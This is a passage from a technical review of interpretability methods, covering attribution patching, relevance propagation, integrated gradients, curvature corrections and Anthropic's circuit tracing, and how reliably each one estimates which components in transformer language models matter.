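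RelP's high correlations on one task also don't guarantee that it finds the right components elsewhere. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared it with a method that averages gradients between two prompts, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Circuits built from the two methods' scores for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the averaging method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. At least one of the methods must often be wrong about which components matter.

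### Normalization or activation functions?

RelP changes several rules at once, so its results for GPT-2 don't show whether normalization or activation functions caused most of the error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from the models themselves. They fine-tuned each model while replacing the changing divisor in its normalization steps with a fixed number, one step at a time. Loss increased only slightly for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

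Attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate in the altered models, although Baroni and colleagues say they had expected it to, based on the literature. It should have improved a lot if normalization were the main source of error, so this result suggests that activation functions are the main reason for RelP's gains in GPT-2. But fine-tuning could have changed other things too, and GIM's scores for input tokens got clearly worse without constant normalization, which suggests that normalization matters more there. A simpler test would be to run RelP with only one of its two rules at a time.

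Baroni and colleagues also show that holding the divisor constant can itself cause errors. In the original GPT-2 Small, they compared each head's direct effect on the correct logit with an estimate that kept the final normalization's divisor fixed. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero after they removed normalization. They were measuring the effect of deleting a head's output, which changes the length of the residual stream. A swap between two similar prompts may leave that length almost unchanged, so holding the divisor constant could work well for attribution patching but badly for deletion.

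### Freezing BERT's attention layer by layer

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested attention more directly. It used BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer from 2018, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Each token's reference score was the change in the logit of the predicted class when that token alone was masked. The paper then compared two versions of relevance propagation. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention weights to the queries and keys, as well as through the values. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes through the values.

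You and your colleagues also froze the weights in only some layers. The table gives the average correlation with the reference scores for short sentences (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB).

| Layers with frozen weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Layer 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.26 |

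On SST, freezing the last six layers helped slightly more than freezing all twelve, and layer 10 gave the largest gain of any single layer. You et al. conclude that the softmax causes the most error in the middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this only weakly, because freezing the first six layers helped more than freezing the last six, and freezing only the last two made the agreement worse. You et al. suggest that longer texts have more correlated words, which might explain the smaller gains on IMDB.

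The choice of test matters too. You et al. also removed tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measured how much the model's responses differed. On that measure, freezing did slightly worse on SST (0.79 against 0.83) and better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

They attribute the error to flat attention, in which several tokens have large but similar scores, and report that several middle and late layers have flatter attention. This is almost the reverse of the worry about sharp attention. Their explanation agrees with the worked example, where freezing helped only the head whose softmax was not saturated.

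However, AttnLRP has a problem that attribution patching doesn't share. Its softmax rule gives score $z_i$ the relevance

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

where $R(s_i)$ is the relevance of the attention weight. Suppose two tokens have equal weights, and the relevance of those weights is 1 and 0. If both scores are 0, both scores get zero relevance. If both are 100, they get 50 and −50, even though the attention weights and the model's output are exactly the same. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the difference between two prompts, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Some of the improvement on SST may therefore come from avoiding this problem, and the BERT results are weak evidence about the accuracy of ordinary gradients.

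The scores from relevance rules can also depend on how a programmer writes the same calculation. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 under a rule that splits each product's relevance equally between its two factors. The three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 if the model multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. Setting any one of them to zero would remove the whole output, so neither result is better justified. RelP's rule for gates makes the same equal split.

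### How much of a real effect runs through attention weights

Researchers can also freeze attention during the forward pass. This measures how much of a real patch's effect depends on changes in attention, independently of any gradient estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a test of this kind, in which whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect. That figure is a total over 18,221 locations (each one part of a sentence at one layer) in six small models, so individual locations may depend on attention much more.

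The share also depends on what the experimenter patches. The same paper tested single directions within a state, which a training procedure had chosen for their effect on the answer. Freezing attention removed 39% of their summed effect. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one such direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer 86% as far as replacing the whole input did. With attention frozen, this fell to 9%. If researchers use gradients to look for similarly small parts of a state, softmax errors could matter much more than the 90% figure suggests.

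Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. It credits the tokens whose values a head copied, but not whatever made the head attend to them, because queries and keys get no relevance. In the John and Mary task, for example, the path from the heads that detect the repeated name to the queries of later heads gets a score of zero. Better agreement on the remaining paths doesn't make up for that if the goal is to explain why the model predicted Mary rather than John. The query-key fix keeps the path and recomputes the weights, so it is better for queries and keys.

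### When direct and indirect effects cancel

Gradients can also produce false negatives even when every individual slope is nearly right. A component can raise the correct logit directly while causing later components to lower it. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

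Kramár and colleagues found this problem among the neurons of Pythia-12B and proposed a remedy called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then combines the sizes of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\right|$$

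Here $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any other layer still gives 0.05. In a 36-layer model, the combined score is about 0.19, which is below the true effect of 0.5 but almost four times the original estimate. That may be enough to get the component checked by real patching.

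To test whether cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A high ratio means that other paths cancel most of the direct effect. Of the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected on the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, indirect effects cancelled about 92% of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio was 0. Its indirect paths might have cancelled each other, but the ratio doesn't measure that.

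Three neurons on one prompt pair show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Cancellation tends to vary between prompts, so attribution patching may miss a neuron on one prompt pair but detect it on another. GradDrop therefore helps less when researchers average over many prompts, and Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons in that case.

Depth could make GradDrop less useful in larger models. It needs an extra backward pass for every layer, although reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the computation. The one informative estimate also counts for less when there are more layers. With the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, the score in the example would be 0.09, less than half the score for 36 layers. If the indirect effect ran through many layers instead of one, blocking any one of them would reveal even less.

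## Can averaging gradients or adding curvature repair the estimates?

Both methods help on some tasks, but neither is dependable. Averaging gradients along a path can recover an effect that a single gradient misses because it is taken in a flat region. Zhang and Wang instead corrected for curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes, in the most important heads of Llama 3.1 8B. This reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5% on the John and Mary task, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on facts. Correcting heads or neurons one at a time can also take more computation than actually patching them, so a few exact measurements are often a better use of compute.

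### Stepping across a flat region

Integrated gradients averages the slope between the starting value and the patched value. In the earlier patch from 8 to −2, the attention weight changed by −0.88, but the ordinary gradient predicted −0.003. At five evenly spaced scores between those values, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, the slopes are 0.0009, 0.0066, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Their average is 0.089, and multiplying it by the distance of −10 gives −0.89, very close to the true change.

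The steep part of the sigmoid is only a few units wide, however far the score moves. Larger moves therefore need more steps:

| Change in score | True change in weight | Estimate with 5 steps | Estimate with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| 16 to −4 | −0.98 | −0.85 | −0.98 |
| 32 to −8 | −1.00 | −0.28 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the five points are 8 units apart and mostly miss the steep part. If larger models had larger scores and larger patches, the number of steps that works in a small model could be too low.

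### Moving every component at once

There are two ways to apply integrated gradients inside a model. The first is to move a single head's activation from its original value to its patched value while everything else stays fixed. With enough steps, this gives the exact effect of patching that head, but it needs a separate series of runs for every head.

Hanna et al. (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a much cheaper version called EAP-IG. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which is attribution patching for the connections between components. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, EAP multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the slope of the measured output $m$ at $v$'s input. EAP-IG averages that slope over $k$ steps between the two prompts:

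$$\text{score}(u,v) = (x_u' - x_u) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{step } j}$$

The usual version runs the model on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings at each step. All the components change together, so $k$ steps are enough to score every connection.

EAP-IG can detect redundant components that gradients and one-at-a-time patching both miss, but its score doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose two components have activations $x = y = 1$ and the output is $1-(1-x)(1-y)$, so either one is enough to produce the full output of 1. Patching just one of them to 0 changes nothing, and both gradients start at 0. If both activations fall to 0 together, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so EAP-IG gives each component a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to the joint effect of −1.

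Hanna et al. found that EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's, even though both methods picked many of the same components as real interventions did. They concluded that measuring overlap with a reference circuit cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

The gains are less consistent on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In Zhang and Wang's comparison of the two methods, EAP-IG had the higher average faithfulness ratio in all six combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the John and Mary task, the ratio rose from 0.27 to 1.64. But the benchmark's second score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, improved only in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B. It got worse on all three tasks in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models.

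### A path that avoids flat regions

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked at the slope along EAP-IG's path for one connection in the John and Mary task. The slope was close to zero in the first and last fifths, so only the middle three fifths contributed much to the score. They argue that the flat stretches make the scores unreliable.

Flat stretches don't necessarily make the estimate inaccurate. In the sigmoid example, two of the five slopes are below 0.01, and the estimate is still within 2% of the true value. Steps in a flat region are wasteful, but adding more steps makes up for that without changing the path.

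EAP-GP chooses its path by following the model's output. Let $G(\gamma)$ be the output at the current point $\gamma$ and $G(x')$ the output at the corrupted end. Each step moves in the direction that brings the two outputs together fastest:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \rVert^2$$

Dividing by the length of $g_j$ keeps the step size the same even where the gradient is small. The method averages the gradients at these points but still multiplies the average by the straight-line distance between the two activations. Unlike integrated gradients scores, the resulting scores therefore don't have to add up to the change in output.

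The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that keep about 2.5% of a model's connections. A faithfulness of 100% means that the circuit performs as well as the full model. In the category task, the model must complete phrases such as "second cousins and other" with the right category, here "relatives".

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 56.9% | 62.5% | 80.1% |
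| GPT-2 Medium, John and Mary | 62.4% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, John and Mary | 82.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, categories | 45.6% | 55.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, categories | 61.1% | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-2 XL, categories | 86.5% | 88.7% | 93.6% |

EAP-GP's lead over plain EAP shrinks from 23 percentage points in GPT-2 Small to less than 1 in GPT-2 XL on John and Mary, and from 22 to 7 on categories. If saturation did more damage in larger models, a method designed to avoid it should have helped more in GPT-2 XL. But keeping 2.5% of connections leaves about 800 in GPT-2 Small and 54,000 in GPT-2 XL, so the larger circuit can tolerate many more errors in the ranking. A fairer test would compare circuits with the same number of connections.

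Small differences between the methods don't mean much. On the year-comparison task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and colleagues report EAP-GP about 2 points ahead of EAP-IG in one table and slightly behind it in another, for circuits of the same size. EAP-GP is also slower. It took 232 seconds on the John and Mary task, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

### Circuits that change from sample to sample

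A better path can improve the estimate for one prompt, but a component's true effect may also differ between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

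Saturation could produce this extra variation. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1 on every prompt, but its gradient is measured in a flat region on half of them. The estimates would be 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest, so their standard deviation would equal their mean. Méloux and colleagues didn't test whether saturation was the cause.

They also ran EAP-IG on many versions of each dataset and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. The overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. The table gives the average overlap on John and Mary, along with the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's:

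| How the dataset varied | GPT-2 Small, overlap | GPT-2 Small, error | Llama 3.2 1B, overlap | Llama 3.2 1B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.67 | 11% | 0.39 | 66% |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.88 | 3% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% | 0.88 | 16% |

They conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The first row supports this, but the Llama circuits in that row reproduced so little of the model's behaviour that their instability isn't surprising. In the other two rows, the Llama circuits worked reasonably well and were about as stable as GPT-2's. The two models also come from different families, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

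The circuit found also depended heavily on the choice of method. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on a year-comparison task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. Six of them gave circuits with almost the same error, 19% or 20%, but their overlap with the median circuit, a kind of average of all seven, ranged from 0.09 to 1. Redundancy could explain this, with different circuits able to do the same job. If so, more accurate gradients wouldn't identify a single correct circuit.

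### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang take a different approach and add a second term to the estimate. Let $\delta$ be the change that a patch makes to an activation, $g$ the slope of the output at the starting point, and $H$ the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes. The true effect $I$ of the patch is

$$I = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \frac{L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

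Attribution patching uses only the first term. The second term corrects for curvature, and $\Phi$ is the remaining error. The constant $L_3$ bounds how quickly the curvature can change along the path.

The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, not the full matrix $H$, which would take a lot of computation. Differentiating the dot product of the slope $g$ and $\delta$ with respect to the activation gives $H\delta$ and requires one extra backward pass. On Pythia-410M, the calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for ordinary attribution patching.

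For large patches, a multi-step version divides the path into $K$ equal parts and applies the correction to each:

$$\hat{I}_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[g_k \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H_k \delta\right]$$

Here $g_k$ and $H_k$ are the slope and Hessian at the start of part $k$. The bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of $K^2$, while the number of backward passes rises to $2K$.

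Zhang and Wang also turn the curvature term into a reliability score, which measures how large the correction is relative to the original estimate $\hat{I} = g \cdot \delta$:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2|\hat{I}|}$$

A score of 0.3 means that the correction would change the estimate by 30%. The next table applies all this to the sigmoid from earlier:

| Change in score | True change in weight | Gradient | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | $R$ |
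|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.95 | 5.0 |
| −2 to 8 | +0.88 | +1.05 | +5.05 | +0.92 | 3.8 |
| 0 to −10 | −0.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −0.55 | 0 |

One curvature step barely changes the estimate for the saturated head in the first row, because a flat region has little slope or curvature. The high reliability score does at least indicate a problem. In the second row, the correction makes a fairly good estimate much worse, because the curve bends upwards at first but soon levels off. In the third row, the patch starts at the steepest point, where the curvature is zero. The score is therefore 0, which suggests a perfect estimate, although the gradient is five times too large.

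The score's performance on real components was also mixed. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Calculating the score already requires $H\delta$, so the one-step correction then takes almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for choosing which components to actually patch or to correct in several steps.

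### Does the curvature result clear local saturation?

Zhang and Wang's main evidence that the error arises downstream of the patched component comes from patching neurons before their nonlinear function. In three model families, the curvature of the model's output with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature raised the error above 750%.

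This is weaker evidence against local saturation than it looks. If a neuron's input is $z$ and its output is $y = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{dy}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2 m}{dy^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local curvature multiplied by the slope of the rest of the network, which differs from neuron to neuron. Suppose the rest of the network is linear, so the second term is zero. If two neurons both have a local curvature of 0.5, but the slopes after them are 0.01 and 2, their total curvatures are 0.005 and 1. Local curvature would cause the whole error for both neurons, yet across many such neurons it could be almost uncorrelated with total curvature. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tried leaves out the slope of the rest of the network, so it would fail in this example too.

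In their own measurements, patching neurons after the activation function instead of before it cut the median error in Pythia-410M about eightfold. Only the activation function lies between those two points, which suggests that it is involved in most of the error.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax. When Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, the rest of the network includes the softmax of every later head, so any saturation there counts as downstream error. Curvature at the starting point is also a poor measure of saturation, because it is close to zero in a flat region. Their result shows that local curvature alone is a bad correction, but not how much of the error comes from saturated attention.

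### Gains and failures

These are Zhang and Wang's errors for the five most important heads. The last column uses the version of integrated gradients that moves one head at a time, which they didn't run on the largest models.

| Model and task | No correction | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
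| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | – |

The correction works well on John and Mary in both GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicts the rest of the path, as in the second row of the sigmoid table.

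Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet for facts the error in Pythia-410M is still 63.9% with 10 steps. More steps didn't help on John and Mary in the same model, where the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The output might change so abruptly that even 35 steps miss the change, which very sharp attention could cause. Or the estimates and the real patches might not measure quite the same thing. Running a few heads with several hundred steps would help decide, because only the error from missing abrupt changes should then disappear.

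The multi-step correction also improved circuits, beating both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of the six benchmark comparisons. The exception was Gemma 2 2B on John and Mary.

### Costs in models with 8 billion parameters or more

Integrated gradients with ten steps per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. EAP-IG would need only ten steps per prompt, regardless of the number of heads, but it measures something different.

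Patching all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt and no backward passes, and it gives the exact effect of each patch. Integrated gradients, run on one head at a time, needs ten times as many forward passes, plus backward passes, and only approximates those effects, so there is little reason to use it this way.

Zhang and Wang describe a faster way to correct every head at once with two backward passes. But if $\delta$ contains the changes to all the heads, the result for head $i$ includes its interactions with the others:

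$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\delta_i + \sum_{j \ne i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\delta_j$$

The estimate for patching head $i$ alone should include only the first term on the right. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that in Qwen3-8B, a typical head's interactions were 5.8 times as large as its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times as large among all 1,152. The shortcut could therefore become less accurate as models gain more heads.

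The same paper timed several methods on Gemma 2 9B. The curvature and integrated-gradient methods corrected the 256 largest of the 14,336 neuron estimates in a layer. The error is the total over all the neurons, relative to the total size of their true effects on John and Mary.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact checks of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
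| One curvature step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five curvature steps | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 steps | 1.31% | 147 |
| Learned correction | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons in five curvature steps took longer than actually patching all 14,336 neurons. Timings depend on the hardware and the code, but the gap is large enough to make curvature corrections hard to recommend for this purpose.

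### Learning corrections from a few exact measurements

The learned correction in the table uses exact measurements in two ways. For each layer, it patches 64 neurons chosen to cover the full range of estimates and adds their median error to the estimate for every neuron it hasn't measured. This works because many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. It then measures 192 more neurons, choosing those with the largest estimates.

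*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared this method with using the same amount of time only to check the largest estimates. The method's average error was 17% to 26% lower in Gemma 2 9B, 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3-32B, where it measured only 1% of the neurons in each layer.

These reductions apply to an error that was already small. Even in Qwen3-32B, ordinary attribution patching needed at most 16 exact checks per layer to bring the average relative error below 2%. Adding the same number to all the unmeasured estimates also leaves their order unchanged, so it hardly helps identify the most important components. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

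A second version of the method learns from one set of prompts and corrects estimates on another, because the errors for a given head tend to be similar throughout a task. After 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, it reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects on facts by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. Curvature corrections had done little to improve estimates on facts in other models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the curvature tests measured only the five most important heads, but they suggest that errors on facts can be consistent even when curvature doesn't predict them.

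On John and Mary, the same procedure increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. A likely reason is that it measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large. Suppose a head's estimate is too high by 0.5 on one prompt in five and correct on the rest. The average estimate is then too high by 0.1. If the procedure measures the head only on the prompts where its estimate is too high, it subtracts 0.5 from the average and leaves it too low by 0.4. Choosing prompts at random would avoid this bias but would use more measurements on heads that hardly matter.

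Where the correction helped, it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used to learn it. For analyses of fewer prompts, checking the largest estimates directly gives better results for the same compute.

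## Which interpretability results have carried over to the largest models?

Researchers have located important attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter model and traced parts of the computation inside commercial models. But most of this work either doesn't use gradients or leaves the softmax out of the gradient calculation, so it can't settle whether sharp attention makes gradient estimates unreliable in the largest models.

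A result can carry over to a larger model in three ways. The method may still be practical to run. It may find the same mechanism, such as heads that copy a name into the answer. Its scores may also still match the effects of real interventions. This last way matters most for the reliability of gradients, because a method can run well on a huge model and still give wrong scores.

### Patching Chinchilla 70B

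*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on the MMLU benchmark. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing among four options, so the researchers could not have studied this ability in the smaller models instead.

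The researchers first measured each component's direct effect on the logit of the correct letter, relative to the other letters. With the final normalization's divisor held constant, these effects add up, so there is no flat region to distort them. Out of 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching all 45 together with activations from a question with a different correct letter moved most of the model's preference to that letter.

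The match was worse for individual components. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, the total effects tracked the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. One head in layer 24 had a surprisingly large total effect. It attends to the text of the correct answer and passes that information to later heads, which use it in their queries to pick out the matching letter.

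That head would make a good test of attribution patching because its main effect runs through the queries of heads that attend strongly to one letter, where a saturated softmax could hide that effect from a gradient estimate. Lieberum and colleagues showed that real patching works at 70 billion parameters, but they did not compute gradient estimates, so their results don't show whether those work at that scale.

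They also only partly understood the letter-picking heads. Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance on ordinary questions, and they seemed to encode something like "the Nth item in a list". When random capital letters replaced A to D, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute.

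### The same task in Pythia models of different sizes

Testing whether a mechanism stays the same as models grow requires a task that small models can also do. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used four such tasks, including the John and Mary task, on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ranked connections with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts, and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

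For John and Mary, they then checked the mechanism by path patching, which patches a component but lets the change reach the output only through chosen later components. They checked three steps:

1. Some heads detect the repeated name.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from that name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name into the answer or suppresses the repeated one.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads in each step generally accounted for more than half of the effect that all possible heads could have had there. In the last step, they accounted for more than 70%. Only the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked the heads that detect duplicate tokens.

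The individual heads were less stable than the mechanism. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, though the model could still do the task. A list of important heads can therefore go out of date even within one model as training continues.

Circuits also tended to contain more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for comparing years, 0.72 for both the John and Mary task and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. The Pythia family has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation needs to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for comparing years does.

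Larger circuits could mean that larger models spread the work over more components, but inaccurate gradients could also produce them. If EAP-IG ranks an important connection too low, the circuit has to include many unimportant ones before it reaches 80% of the performance. Patching every connection exactly would have taken too much compute, so Tigges and colleagues' data don't show which explanation is right. They left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search for the same reason, and they warn that harder tasks may not follow the same pattern.

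### Circuit tracing makes the attributions linear

A more radical way to deal with misleading slopes is to study a substitute for the model in which the slopes between components are constant. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this approach at Anthropic. It has three steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to a recognizable concept.
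2. Run the original model on a prompt and freeze its attention weights and normalization divisors at the values they take.
3. Add error terms that make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong on this prompt, so that the substitute's output matches the original exactly.

The attribution from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s input with respect to it. This is input times gradient, applied to a network where it makes no linear approximation error. If a feature receives attributions of 3, 2 and −1, its input is exactly 4.

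The features themselves still have flat regions, because each feature outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for "can't answer" gets an input of 4 by default and −5 from features that respond to a famous name. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive and the graph leaves it out. Yet the model may be answering because this feature is inactive, since its input would be 4 without the famous name. Ameisen and colleagues found a mechanism of this kind. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph by hand, but they first have to guess which of the tens of millions matter.

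The substitute is also imperfect. With 10 million features, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model released in 2024, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features. Larger models may need far more features to reach the same accuracy, although these two models differ in more than size. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the 18-layer model's substitute predicted the same next token as the original half the time when it ran without the error terms or the frozen attention.

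### Do interventions confirm the traced circuits?

Ameisen and colleagues tested their attributions by changing features in the original model. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the earlier feature had on the later one. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how disturbances spread through the substitute and through the original model. One layer after the disturbance, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the error at that layer came from the direction of the response rather than its size. The errors compounded over more layers, and the predicted sizes could become very wrong, which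 Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the frozen normalization divisors.

These checks don't test the softmax, because the perturbation experiments also held the attention weights fixed. Holding them fixed is reasonable when testing a graph that omits changes in attention. But if a feature mainly affects where a head attends, its attribution and its measured effect could agree because both are close to zero.

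*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt made the model answer "Sacramento".

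In another example, the model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the previous line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the final word's probability, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Changes to the output are the most convincing part of this evidence. The intervention holds some activations at their new values up to a chosen layer, which partly guarantees agreement with the graph before that layer but not in the final answer.

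Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That fraction is a judgement of usefulness, not an accuracy rate. The published examples come from the successes, and even for those, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What is lost when attention is frozen

Some of the failures occur because the graph doesn't show why an attention head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds the earlier "Sally" because it comes after "Aunt".

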